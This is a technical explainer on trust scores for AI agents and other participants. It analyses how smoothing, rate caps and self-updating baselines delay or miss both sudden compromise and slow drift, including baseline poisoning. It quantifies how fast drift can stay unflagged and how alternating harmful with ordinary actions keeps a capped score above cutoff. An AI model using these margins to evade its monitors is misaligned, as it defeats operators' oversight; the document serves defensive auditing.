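# Detecting slow drift and sudden compromise when trust scores are smoothed or rate-limited

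## What trust scores are and how smoothing and rate limits change them

A trust score is a number that summarises how reliable a participant's recent behaviour has been, with higher scores meaning more reliable. The participant can be a trader on a website, a computer on a network, a sensor or an AI agent (a program built on a language model that reads files, calls other software and sends messages on someone's behalf). The score affects what the participant may read or change, how much weight its data carry, or whether others deal with it at all.

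Microsoft (2026) released a governance toolkit that scores AI agents from 0 to 1000 and sorts them into five tiers. Under the moderate settings in Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, an agent needs 200 points to read data, 600 to send email and 700 to deploy software.

Earlier work on reputation dealt with anonymous peer-to-peer file-sharing networks, where self-replicating fake files could spread easily. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, proposed giving every peer a single global trust value that reflects its history of uploads.

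A sensor's trust score usually determines how much its data counts, rather than whether it gets access. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) consider cars and roadside units that pool what they detect at a city junction. Each car or unit has a trust value between 0 and 1, and a distrusted one has less effect on the shared picture of the traffic. In an older paper, *Reputation-based framework for high integrity sensor networks* (2008), small wireless sensors rate one another, because a corrupted reading is hard to spot once the network has merged it with good ones.

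Each of these systems starts with a raw score, a judgement about a single action or observation. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes one way to produce it, in which a second language model grades each of the agent's responses from 0.0 to 1.0 against a rubric, while a log shows which tools the agent called. The system then averages the raw scores or limits their effect to produce the published score, on which permissions depend.

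A raw score can only reflect what the judge notices. In the model in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), an undetected lie leaves the sender's reputation unchanged, so the reputation settles above the sender's true honesty. Damping cannot correct this, because it only changes how fast the published score responds to misbehaviour that the raw scores register.

### Why designers damp the score

The most obvious reason to smooth trust scores is noise. A language-model judge can give different marks to two equally good responses, and a trustworthy agent can fail because a tool is broken. Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for the same toolkit, gives "smoothing over noise" as a reason for averaging. Hallyburton and Pajic object to earlier methods that need perfect perception, because real detectors miss objects and report ones that do not exist. Their method estimates trust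 in a unit over many frames rather than one.

Wrongly cutting off a trustworthy participant can also do harm. In the agent network described in *Skillsets on the Chain* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a smart contract (a program that runs automatically on a blockchain) can blacklist an agent's cryptographic key or confiscate its deposit if its score falls below the revocation threshold. *ReputationChain* (Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated newcomers to a supply chain who behaved honestly but traded seldom. A rule that pulled every score towards a neutral 0.5 over time left 36% of them rated low-trust. Slowing that pull for participants with more verified transactions, which made their scores change more slowly, reduced the figure to 17%. This is simulation evidence about one decay rule.

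Another problem is that when an agent's score is near a cutoff, noise alone will switch a permission on and off, perhaps halfway through a task. Averaging reduces these fluctuations in the score, and some designs, such as the one in AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, also require a higher score to gain a tier than to keep it.

### Four ways to damp a score

Write xₜ for the raw score of action number t, and Tₜ for the published score after it.

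**Rolling mean.** The published score is the plain average of the last n raw scores:

Tₜ = (xₜ + xₜ₋₁ + … + xₜ₋ₙ₊₁) / n

Each raw score has weight 1/n for n actions and then drops out. If successive raw scores are independent with standard deviation σ, the average has standard deviation σ/√n. Because each score loses its full weight at once, the published score can rise after an ordinary action if a bad action from n steps ago has just left the average.

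**Exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA).** The new value mixes the latest raw score with the old published score:

Tₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Tₜ₋₁, with λ between 0 and 1

Substituting the formula into itself shows that the raw score from m actions ago has weight λ(1 − λ)ᵐ, so old evidence loses influence gradually instead of being dropped all at once. In an example from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on monitoring production processes, λ is 0.2 and the expected value is 50. A first reading of 40.2 moves the average only to 48.0. The system needs to store only one number per participant, which partly explains the method's popularity.

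Over a long run, the standard deviation of the EWMA approaches σ√(λ/(2 − λ)). A rolling mean over n observations has standard deviation σ/√n, so an EWMA removes as much noise as a rolling mean over n = 2/λ − 1 observations. That window is 19 observations for λ = 0.1 and 99 for λ = 0.02.

Anyone auditing such a monitor should read the formula and not the name of the parameter. In *Dynamic Persuasion* the symbol ρ multiplies the new evidence. Gao and colleagues use the same ρ, under the name "credit inertia factor", for the weight on the old score. A setting of 0.9 therefore makes the first score very jumpy and the second very sluggish. (Documentation can mislead on cutoffs too: the standard tier starts at 400 points in Microsoft's tutorial and at 500 in its calibration guide.)

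Combining several averages damps the score further. Microsoft keeps a separate EWMA with weight 0.1 for each of five aspects of behaviour, and security has a weight of 0.25 in the total. If an agent with a perfect security record steps outside its permitted boundary once, and the engine records a 0 for that event, the security average falls by a tenth and the total falls by 25 points out of 1000. The tutorial describes the effect of boundary violations as "outsized", which is true relative to the other aspects, but the drop is small for an agent with a high score because automatic revocation comes at 300.

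**Beta posterior mean.** Here the system counts good and bad evidence. With g good and b bad observations, Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, estimate the probability that the next one will be good as

T = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

The name comes from the beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability. The added 1 and 2 represent the prior, the assumption before any evidence arrives, as one imaginary good observation and one imaginary bad one. A newcomer therefore starts at 0.5. Seven good observations and one bad one give a score of 8/10, or 0.8.

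Early evidence moves a score less when the prior is heavier. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) applies such a score to notes that coding agents share, on a scale from 0 to 10. The prior counts as ten imaginary votes from agents and three from humans, split evenly between good and bad. A well-documented new note starts at 7.0. If three agents and one human then vote for it and nobody votes against it, its score rises only to 7.71.

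As evidence accumulates, the prior affects the score less, but so does each new observation. One more bad observation takes the participant with seven good and one bad from 0.80 to 0.73, but takes a participant with 700 good and 100 bad only from 0.874 to 0.873. A long record therefore makes the score hard to move, which is a problem if someone takes over the participant.

Jøsang and Ismail use a forgetting factor φ between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the old counts by φ before adding each new observation, so the total evidence levels off at 1/(1 − φ) observations' worth, or 50 when φ is 0.98. The score then behaves much like an EWMA with λ = 1 − φ.

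Another approach is to count bad evidence more heavily than good. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) scores AI agents that write to a shared memory and blocks an agent from writing when its score is below 0.3. In one test, an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began injecting contradictory content. By the end of 200 operations, its score had fallen from 0.902 to 0.249. With the same prior but equal weights for good and bad evidence, the score would have been near 0.50, and the agent could still have written to the memory. The lower score presumably reflects the larger weight Bhardwaj gives to negative signals.

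**Cap on change per update.** The published score moves towards the raw score, but by no more than c at a time:

Tₜ = Tₜ₋₁ + max(−c, min(c, xₜ − Tₜ₋₁))

Unlike an average, a cap changes the published score by the same amount for any deviation larger than c. With c = 0.01, a published score of 0.90 drops to 0.89 whether the next raw score is 0.85 or 0. A designer can also cap an averaged score by using the average in place of xₜ. The cap can differ for rises and falls. For example, Microsoft limits rises to 50 points a day but lets violations lower the score immediately.

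Microsoft lists this cap as "rate limiting on score changes", and from here on "rate limit" has only that meaning. The term more commonly refers to a limit on the number of requests. Microsoft's toolkit also has a similar control. In the tutorial's example, an agent that makes more than 100 tool calls in 60 seconds is quarantined. That control is separate and doesn't affect how fast the score changes.

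### Changes, alarms and delays

A sudden compromise is an abrupt change in behaviour between one observation and the next. For example, an attacker might steal an agent's credentials, or the agent might read a web page with hidden malicious instructions and start to follow them. A slow drift, such as a sensor gradually losing its calibration, spreads the change over many observations, and each step is small compared with normal variation.

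Slow drift and sudden compromise describe changes in an agent's behaviour, not in its score. Bhardwaj classifies the agent that turned bad after 100 operations under "gradual erosion", but it is a sudden compromise by the definitions used here, because its behaviour changed in one step and only its score changed gradually.

To detect either kind of change, a monitor needs a baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour to compare new scores against. A fixed baseline doesn't change after the operator records it. A self-updating baseline incorporates recent behaviour, so it stays current when the participant's legitimate work changes, but it can also start to count behaviour that has begun to go wrong as normal.

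A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm for it. The time until a false alarm and the detection delay both vary from run to run, so statisticians summarise them with the average run length (ARL), the mean number of observations until an alarm. A good monitor has a long ARL while the participant is healthy and a short one after a change.

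Some alarms fire whenever a single observation lies more than three standard deviations from the healthy mean. For normally distributed data, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives such an alarm an average run length (ARL) of 370 observations when nothing has changed. A monitor that scores one action a minute would therefore raise a false alarm about every six hours. The ARL falls to 44 once the mean has shifted by one standard deviation, and to 2 for a shift of three.

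### Why damping and detection pull against each other

Damping protects a reliable participant by giving each new observation little weight. After a compromise, however, only the new observations reflect it, and the published score still includes the good record from before. With a rolling mean, making the window four times as long halves the noise, but old evidence then takes four times as long to drop out.

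Smoothing can speed up the detection of small shifts. In the same textbook chapter, an EWMA with λ = 0.2 needs about 10 observations on average to reveal a shift of one standard deviation, against 44 for the test on single observations, and it raises fewer false alarms (an ARL of 465 against 370). It is slightly slower only for the large shift of three standard deviations, at 2.4 observations against 2. The EWMA detects the small shift sooner because averaging reduces noise, which lets the designer set the alarm limits closer to the healthy mean.

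A permission cutoff usually lacks that adjustment. The 700-point cutoff for deploying software is based on the harm a bad deployment could do, and it stays at 700 however little the smoothed score fluctuates. The smoothed score must therefore change by as much as the raw score to reach the cutoff, but it changes more slowly. The problem comes from combining a smoothed score with a fixed and distant cutoff, which is common in the designs above.

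### A running example

A simple numerical example, used throughout, makes the trade-off easier to judge. An AI agent receives a raw score between 0 and 1 after each action. While the agent is healthy, its raw scores have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The published score starts at 0.90, and the system cuts the agent's permissions when that score falls below 0.70.

That cutoff is four standard deviations below the healthy mean. Ordinary variation would almost never push even a raw score that low, so damping mainly guards against the occasional action that the judge misreads or that fails through no fault of the agent. The calculations treat successive raw scores as independent unless stated otherwise. In practice the scores will often be correlated, because agents tend to get runs of similar tasks.

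The example has four settings, each applied on its own unless the text names a combination:

| Damping | Setting | Effect of the newest raw score |
|---|---|---|
| EWMA, faster | λ = 0.1 | weight of 0.1 |
| EWMA, slower | λ = 0.02 | weight of 0.02 |
| Rolling mean | last 50 actions | weight of 0.02 |
| Cap on change | 0.01 per action, up or down | moves the score by at most 0.01 |

The slower EWMA and the rolling mean give the newest score the same weight. As scores age, the EWMA gives them less and less weight but never drops them, while the rolling mean drops each one after 50 actions. The Beta mean has no row because its speed depends on how long the agent has already been working.

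## Calculating the delay after a sudden compromise

Suppose an attacker takes over the agent in the running example, and its raw scores fall from 0.90 to 0.30 and stay there. The agent keeps its permissions until its published score falls below 0.70. The delay is the number of compromised actions up to and including the one that takes the score below that cutoff. If we ignore noise, we can calculate the delay for each kind of damping with one line of algebra.

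**EWMA.** Each action closes a share λ of the remaining gap between the published score and 0.30. After k compromised actions,

Tₖ = 0.30 + 0.60(1 − λ)ᵏ

This is below 0.70 once (1 − λ)ᵏ is below 2/3, which requires k > ln(2/3) / ln(1 − λ). For λ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 3.8, so the delay is 4 actions. For λ = 0.02 it is 20.1, so the delay is 21.

**Rolling mean.** Each compromised action replaces a 0.90 in the window with a 0.30, which lowers a 50-action mean by 0.60/50 = 0.012. The score has to fall by more than 0.20, which takes 17 actions.

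**Cap on change.** The score falls by 0.01 per action. It stands at exactly 0.70 after 20 actions and crosses on the 21st.

Noise would typically shift these figures by an action or two. The severity of the compromise matters much more:

| Raw score after the compromise | EWMA, λ = 0.1 | EWMA, λ = 0.02 | 50-action mean | Cap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 13 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 21 | 17 | 21 |
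| 0.60 | 11 | 55 | 34 | 21 |
| 0.65 | 16 | 80 | 41 | 21 |
| above 0.70 | never | never | never | never |

The delay under a cap does not depend on severity, so a cap is the slowest of the four against blatant sabotage but faster than the slower EWMA against mild misbehaviour. None of the four detects a compromise that leaves the raw scores above the cutoff.

### From delay to harm

The delay counts the actions that the agent takes with permissions it should already have lost. Even an undamped score allows one such action, because the judge can only score an action after it happens. The faster EWMA allows three more, and the cap allows twenty more. If each action leaks one customer record, twenty more records leak under the cap than with an undamped score. If the first action deletes the database, a trust score is the wrong protection to rely on, whether or not it is damped.

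These figures assume an update after every action. If the system instead updates the score once an hour, with the same cap of 0.01 per update, the score takes 21 hours to cross the cutoff. An agent that acts once a minute performs 1,260 actions in that time. Anyone auditing a cap should check whether it applies per action or per unit of time, because with a cap per unit of time, a faster agent can do more harm before its score crosses the cutoff.

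A compromised agent may also do some of its normal work. If harmful actions scoring 0.30 alternate with ordinary ones scoring 0.90, the slower EWMA crosses the cutoff after 53 actions, 27 of them harmful. The capped score never crosses it, because it falls to 0.89 after each harmful action and returns to 0.90 after the next ordinary one.

Raising the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.80 also shortens the delay. After a fall to 0.30, the delay drops from 4 actions to 2 with the faster EWMA, and from 21 to 11 with the cap. A system can therefore withdraw its most dangerous permissions first by giving them a higher cutoff.

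*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes an authorization layer that checks every tool call an AI agent proposes. In its sample banking policy, an agent needs a trust score of at least 0.8 to send money, and the system revokes everything and isolates the agent if the score falls below 0.3. Each anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7. From the default starting score of 0.8, three anomalies in a row reduce the score to 0.560, 0.392 and then 0.274, so the agent can't get a new authorization to send money after the first and is isolated after the third. An agent with a perfect score of 1.0 would fall below 0.3 after four.

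Some of those anomalies do no damage, because Suresh and Gao count refused requests as well as executed calls that the host system labels anomalous. An attacker who keeps probing the gate can therefore lose the agent's permissions before any harmful call succeeds. Across 23 configurations, isolation took between 1 and 10 anomalies. The legitimate request in each trial still went through, but one request per trial is little evidence of how often such a steep penalty would cut off a well-behaved agent.

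### Chaining smoothing and a cap

When a system smooths the raw score and then caps how fast the average may change, the slower stage roughly sets the delay. With λ = 0.1, the average drops to 0.84 after one compromised action, but the cap only lets the published score fall to 0.89. The published score then falls by 0.01 per action and crosses the threshold on the 21st, as it would with the cap alone. With λ = 0.02, the delay is also 21 actions, because the average itself falls by only about 0.01 per action.

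The delay is longer if the cap comes first, because the average then receives a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop and trails that decline by up to c(1 − λ)/λ. For λ = 0.1, the maximum lag is 0.09, or nine actions' worth of decline.

| Damping | Delay with λ = 0.1 | Delay with λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| EWMA alone | 4 | 21 |
| EWMA, then a cap of 0.01 | 21 | 21 |
| Cap of 0.01, then EWMA | 29 | 52 |
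| EWMA applied twice | 11 | 59 |

The double smoothing in the last row can happen by accident, for instance when one team publishes a smoothed score and another smooths it again before deciding on permissions. After k actions, a fraction (1 − λ)ᵏ(1 + λk) of the original gap remains, compared with (1 − λ)ᵏ for a single EWMA.

*A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (Knoth, Woodall and colleagues, 2021) criticises double averages of this kind because they give old observations more weight than current ones. With λ = 0.1, the double average gives the latest raw score a weight of 0.01 and the scores from eight and nine actions ago a weight of 0.039 each.

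Double smoothing removes more noise than single smoothing with the same λ, but a single average with a smaller λ can match it and react faster. An EWMA with λ of about 0.051 removes as much noise as the double average with λ = 0.1, and it crosses the cutoff in 8 actions instead of 11. Knoth and colleagues similarly find that the apparent detection advantage of double averages comes from unfair comparisons, either with a weak competitor or in tests where the change happens as soon as monitoring begins.

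Summing several components into one trust score can prevent detection of a sudden compromise, not just delay it. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) computes trust as a weighted sum of recent behaviour, reputation among peers, past performance and compliance with policy. If the four weights are equal, all components start at 0.90 and only the behaviour component drops to 0.30, the total falls only to 0.75, which is still above a cutoff of 0.70. Detection then depends on how soon the compromise lowers the other components.

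### How a long good record slows the fall

The delay for an EWMA that has settled at 0.90 is the same whether the agent has worked for a day or a year, but the delay for a Beta mean that never discounts old observations grows with the length of the record.

Take a Beta(2,1) prior, which stands for two imaginary good observations and one bad one, and count every real observation as one unit. After 100 good observations and b bad ones, the score is

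T = 102 / (103 + b)

The trust score falls below 0.3 only when b is greater than 237, so the compromised agent can misbehave 238 times, more than twice the length of its good record, before it reaches that cutoff. A cutoff of 0.70 reduces the number to 43. After 1,000 good observations, the numbers are 2,338 for the 0.3 cutoff and 429 for the 0.70 cutoff. For a long record of g good observations and a cutoff h, the delay is roughly g(1 − h)/h.

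Industrial statisticians found the same problem with the "progressive mean", which gives equal weight to every observation since monitoring began. Knoth and colleagues report that it is powerful against changes present from the start but "grossly under-performed" on later ones. A Beta score will therefore look much better at detecting malicious behavior in a test where the agent is malicious from its first action than in one where an established agent is taken over.

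Forgetting limits the delay. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, the delay falls from 238 bad observations to 59, and it cannot exceed 64 however long the agent's good record is. A window has a similar effect. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for autonomous agents, calculates its Beta score from only the latest 100 operations, which would limit the delay to 72 bad observations with the prior and the 0.3 cutoff used here. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* also makes trust decay over time, so that past good conduct does not hide current malicious activity. That decay acts in the absence of positive evidence, so it would do less against a compromised agent that continues some of its ordinary work.

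#### SuperLocalMemory's update rule and its test

Bhardwaj's shared memory system, SuperLocalMemory, has an update rule that slows down explicitly with age:

new trust = old trust + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

Here δ is the size of the latest signal and n is the number of signals the agent has already received. Agents start with a trust score of 1.0, and flagged content has a δ of −0.03. This signal lowers a new agent's score by the full 0.03, but after 1,000 earlier signals it lowers the score by only 0.03/11, or less than 0.003.

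Adding up the shrinking steps gives the delay. An agent at 1.0 with n earlier signals needs about 0.263 × (100 + n) flagged items to fall to 0.3, the limit for writing to the memory. That is about 26 for a new agent and about 290 for one with 1,000 earlier signals. Bhardwaj presents the shrinking steps as a source of stability, and they protect an established agent from a few mistaken flags, but they also give whoever takes over that agent about eleven times as many attempts as they would have with a new agent.

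Bhardwaj's evidence that SuperLocalMemory copes with such takeovers is a test in which an agent turned bad after 100 operations and its trust fell from 0.902 to 0.249. Instead of using the published update rule, the test calculates trust as the mean of a Beta distribution with a Beta(2,1) prior, so agents start at 0.667 rather than 1.0. It is also unclear how the test weights operations, since counting each as one unit would give 0.990 after 100 good operations, not the reported 0.902. The result is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the published update rule would react.

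The two reported scores allow a rough estimate of the delay within the test. If every bad operation has the same weight, the reciprocal of a Beta mean rises by the same amount each time. Here it rises from 1/0.902 = 1.11 to 1/0.249 = 4.02 over 100 bad operations, and it passes the write-access threshold, 1/0.3 = 3.33, at about the 77th. On this estimate, roughly three quarters of the attack took place before the agent lost its write access, a delay that is not apparent from Bhardwaj's description of the outcome as a 72% fall in trust.

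#### When missing evidence counts as neutral evidence

A score can also become hard to move when no real evidence has arrived. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined a later version of the software in their own installations. Its model of how far to trust each source had recorded 629 observations about 37 sources, but all 37 still had a score of exactly 0.5 because every observation was a default value of 0.5, which the software recorded when it had no real evidence. For these sources the delay was infinite, since no bad evidence ever reached the score.

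Neutral entries make a score less responsive to real evidence that arrives later, because each one adds half a unit to both the good and the bad count. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that one good observation moves a fresh Beta(1,1) score by 0.167, but by only 0.0025 after 200 neutral entries.

The same thing happens to bad evidence. If 200 neutral entries follow the 100 good observations in the earlier example, the score falls from 0.990 to 0.667, but it then takes 371 bad observations to bring the score below 0.3, instead of 238. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same default in the part of their software that learns how to search the memory, and changed it so that an event with no observed outcome leaves the counts unchanged.

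They also found that a mechanism meant to forget more quickly any material from distrusted sources had been using a trust value of 1.0 for everything. None of these faults produced an error message. A delay calculated from the formula should therefore be checked by feeding a few known bad scores into the running system and watching how the published score changes.

### Inertia in a smoothed alarm

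A separate alarm on the smoothed score avoids most of the delay, because its limit can be much closer to the healthy mean than the permission cutoff is. Designers usually set the limits for an EWMA at L standard deviations of the average above and below the healthy mean, often with L = 3. In the running example with λ = 0.1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.0115, so the limits are about 0.866 and 0.934. If the raw scores fall to 0.30, the first action lowers the average from 0.90 to 0.84 and raises the alarm.

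But the average will not always be at 0.90 when the attack starts. After a run of unusually good scores it may be near the upper limit, and bad scores then take longer to bring it down to the lower limit. Statisticians call this effect inertia. One measure of it is the signal resistance, the largest deviation in a single observation that raises no immediate alarm.

For a Shewhart test, which compares each observation on its own with fixed limits, the signal resistance is the limit itself, usually 3 standard deviations. For an EWMA, it depends on the current value of the average. The worst-case calculation uses s for the standard deviation of the average, σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), and measures all values from the healthy mean.

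1. The average stands at its upper limit, +Ls.
2. The next observation lies d below the mean, so the new average is (1 − λ)Ls − λd.
3. An alarm requires this value to be below −Ls, which means that λd must exceed (2 − λ)Ls.
4. Dividing by λ and substituting for s gives d > Lσ√((2 − λ)/λ).

The worst-case signal resistance is therefore L√((2 − λ)/λ) standard deviations of a single observation. With L = 3, it is about 13 for λ = 0.1 and almost 30 for λ = 0.02, compared with 3 for the Shewhart test. In the running example, 30 standard deviations equal 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so in the worst case no single raw score could set off the alarm.

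These numbers describe only the first observation after the change. If the raw scores stay at 0.30, the faster EWMA raises its alarm on the second action instead of the first in the worst case, and the slower one on the third instead of the second. Inertia adds one action to the delay here, while the distance to the permission cutoff adds between 4 and 21.

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, found a similarly modest effect for an EWMA with λ of about 0.13. After a shift of three standard deviations, the EWMA needed an average of 4.21 observations to detect it in the worst case and 2.61 from a typical position. For a shift of five standard deviations, the averages were 2.71 and 1.68. They call the worst case "highly unlikely" and note that adding a Shewhart limit guards against it.

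How unlikely this is depends on the raw scores. If they are independent and roughly normal, the average is more than two of its own standard deviations above the mean only about 2% of the time. It will be that high more often for an agent that gets a run of easy tasks. Ghasemian and Noorossana (2024) studied the probability of such resistance when a temporary shift has already gone unnoticed, and concluded that inertia can sometimes be a serious problem. They propose choosing an EWMA's settings to limit that probability as well as to keep the average delay short. Their conclusion is compatible with that of Lucas and Saccucci, who assume the process was healthy until the change.

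Another weakness is that trust monitors often raise alarms only for falls in the average, so they don't respond when it passes the upper limit. A long run of perfect scores could then bring the average close to 1.0, and from there the faster EWMA would need three actions scored 0.30 to raise the alarm.

A barrier fixes this by resetting the average to the healthy mean whenever the average rises above it. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) describes the mirror image of this barrier for alarms on rising variance, and notes that inertia is also weaker when the monitored quantity has a natural bound. The ceiling of 1.0 on a trust score is such a bound, but it helps only if the healthy mean is close to it. With the barrier, the worst-case signal resistance for λ = 0.1 falls from 13 to about 7 standard deviations. The alarm limit then needs retuning, because keeping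 the average from rising above the mean causes more false alarms at the old limit.

A CUSUM, which keeps a running total of deviations beyond a small allowance, has a built-in barrier of this kind. Its total for downward deviations can't go below zero, so good scores can cancel earlier bad ones but can't build up a surplus. *A Study on the Effects of Trends Due to Inertia* (Khoo and Teh, 2009) found in simulations that inertia affected the EWMA but not the CUSUM.

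## Finding the slow drift that a monitor cannot see

A sudden compromise usually triggers an alarm, even if damping delays it, but a decline spread over hundreds of actions may never trigger one. A cutoff on the score's level, a test for jumps and a comparison with a self-updating baseline can all miss slow change. The monitor's settings determine how much drift each method can miss, so an auditor can calculate it before anything goes wrong.

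### Declines that settle above the cutoff

A permission cutoff misses a slow drift that stops above it, just as it misses a sudden compromise of the same size. If the healthy mean is μ and the cutoff is h, the cutoff misses any decline smaller than μ − h, which is 0.20 in the running example. An agent whose raw scores drift down to 0.72 and stay there therefore keeps its permissions.

Random variation sometimes reveals such a decline by pushing the published score below 0.70. This happens about 4% of the time with λ = 0.1 and almost never with λ = 0.02, so heavier smoothing makes the decline even harder to detect.

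The average can also hide quite serious misbehaviour. If one action in five is harmful and scores 0.30 while the rest score 0.90, the slower EWMA settles around 0.78 and rarely drops below the cutoff, so the agent could go on taking harmful actions at that rate.

### Changes in steps smaller than the jump limit

A jump test raises an alarm when the published score changes by more than J in one update. It misses any decline made in steps of J or less, however large the total. With J = 0.05, a score can fall from 0.90 to 0.70 in four updates without an alarm.

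Damping can disable the test. If the cap c is smaller than J, like the running example's cap of 0.01, the published score can't move far enough in one update to trigger it.

Smoothing has a similar effect. An EWMA changes by λ times the difference between the new raw score and the old average, so the test fires only if that difference is larger than J/λ. The difference must exceed 0.5 when λ = 0.1 and 2.5 when λ = 0.02, and the second is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. A 50-action mean can move by at most 0.02 per action, which is also too little to trigger the test. The test can therefore never fire under three of the four settings in the running example, so an auditor who finds no jump alarms in the log should check whether any were possible.

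On raw scores the test could raise an alarm, but its limit would have to allow for noise. The difference between successive raw scores has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a limit at three standard deviations is 0.21. A drift of 0.003 per action is one-seventieth of that limit.

Comparing each software version only with the one before it also hides slow drift. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying systems built on language models, measures how often two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request, such as answering it or escalating it to a person. If ten updates each change 2% of the outcomes, up to 20% may have changed since the first version, though each comparison shows only 2%. *RADE* recommends running every update on a persistent set of requests, which would also let the operator compare the newest version with the first.

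### Baselines that follow the drift

Suppose the monitor uses an EWMA of the raw scores as its baseline and flags any raw score more than L below that baseline. The raw scores then start to fall by d per action. Let G be the gap between the baseline and the newest raw score, measured just before the baseline updates.

1. The update moves the baseline a share λ of the way towards the raw score, so the gap shrinks to (1 − λ)G.
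2. The next raw score is lower by d, so the new gap is (1 − λ)G + d.
3. The gap stops growing when G = (1 − λ)G + d, which gives G = d/λ.

(The lag of c(1 − λ)/λ given earlier for a cap followed by an EWMA is the same quantity measured just after the update.)

The gap approaches d/λ from below. If d is less than λL, the gap never reaches L and, noise aside, the monitor never flags the drift, however far the scores fall. With λ = 0.02 and L = 0.15, λL is 0.003 per action. At that rate, the raw scores fall by 0.30 in 100 actions, to 0.60, while the baseline falls only to 0.73. The slower EWMA in the running example is the same average as the baseline, so the published score is also about 0.73, and the agent keeps its permissions until the 111th action.

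| Weight λ of the newest score in the baseline | Fastest drift that escapes a band of 0.15 | Actions needed to lose 0.30 at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 per action | 20 |
| 0.02 | 0.003 per action | 100 |
| 0.002 | 0.0003 per action | 1,000 |
| 0 (frozen baseline) | none | flagged once the loss passes 0.15 |

A large λ shortens the delay in the published score, but it also makes the baseline follow slow drift more closely, so the monitor misses more of it. A single average therefore can't work well as both the score and the baseline.

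The formula ignores noise, which matters a lot when the monitor compares single raw scores with the baseline. Near the limit of 0.003 per action, the gap takes up most of the band, and after 100 actions about a third of the raw scores would fall outside it. A drift has to be slower to stay inconspicuous. At 0.0005 per action, the gap is only 0.025, and the monitor raises three or four alarms in the 600 actions it takes to lose 0.30. A healthy agent would cause about one over the same 600 actions. An operator who looks at each alarm separately could easily dismiss them all.

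Drift at these speeds is plausible for AI agents, although the evidence comes from simulation. In *Agent Drift* (2026), a stability index for simulated agents fell by 0.0016 per interaction over the first hundred interactions and by 0.0038 per interaction between interactions 300 and 400. A self-updating baseline with the settings above would miss the early decline and might flag the later one. A fixed cutoff of 0.85 on the same index detected the drift after a median of 73 interactions.

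A single decline can also pass all three tests. If the raw scores fall by 0.0025 per action for 72 actions and level off at 0.72, they stay above the cutoff, each step is far below the jump limit, and the gap to the baseline never reaches 0.15.

### Gradual poisoning of learned baselines

An adversary can cause such drift deliberately. Security researchers call this poisoning because the adversary corrupts the data a detector uses to learn what is normal.

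Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector that used principal component analysis (PCA) to find unusual traffic on a backbone network. PCA finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in the data, and the detector flagged traffic that didn't fit them. The researchers tested the detector on measurements from the 12-site Abilene network, assuming that an adversary controlled one site and added traffic there before launching a denial-of-service attack.

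With clean training data, the PCA-based detector missed 4% of attacks. A week of poisoning that raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% increased the miss rate to 24%. Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a "boiling frog" strategy, in which the poisoning grew slowly over several retraining periods. When traffic rose by 5% from week to week for three weeks, the attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection. Using more principal components didn't protect the detector, and Rubinstein and colleagues left robust versions of PCA to future work.

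Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far such poisoning can move the centre of a detector, which is the stored average of past data. The detector flags any point more than a fixed radius from the centre and updates the centre only with points inside that radius. They assume the adversary knows the detector and its current state, and they measure the centre's displacement, D, in radii.

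| Situation | Displacement after i adversarial points |
|---|---|
| The detector remembers everything, starting from n points | at most ln(1 + i/n) |
| The detector keeps the weight of n points (an EWMA with λ = 1/n) | i/n in the worst case |
| As above, but the adversary supplies only a fraction ν of the data | at most ν/(1 − ν) on average, however long it lasts |

The second row is the drift limit derived above, with λL per action written as 1/n of a radius per point. With n = 50 and a radius of 0.15, moving the baseline by 0.30 takes 100 points. If the detector keeps every past point, the same shift takes about 320 points, and a shift twice as large takes about 2,700.

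How much the bound in the last row helps a trust monitor depends on whose data go into the baseline. If each agent has its own baseline, a compromised agent supplies all of the data after the takeover, so the bound offers no protection. If 20 equally active agents share a baseline and one of them is compromised, ν is 0.05 and the compromised agent can shift the baseline by about 0.05 radii, or 0.008 in the running example. However, a shared baseline fits each agent less well. The bound also assumes that the average of the honest data stays the same.

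Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days and on attacks using 20 known exploits. An adversary with full control of the incoming data had to replace 2% to 35% of the training data before the detector accepted the attack. An adversary whose data was mixed with that of honest users had to supply roughly 5% to 15% of the incoming data, depending on the exploit.

Their defence is to stop updating the baseline when the false alarm rate exceeds a limit, and they found 0.5% workable in their setting. This can detect drift because, as the centre moves away from normal data, some of those data fall outside the radius and trigger false alarms. For one exploit, the theory predicted that the adversary would need 15.2% of the traffic; in simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. To use this defence, a trust monitor would need actions known to be good, because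 otherwise it can't tell false alarms from true ones.

### Legitimate change and the cost of a frozen baseline

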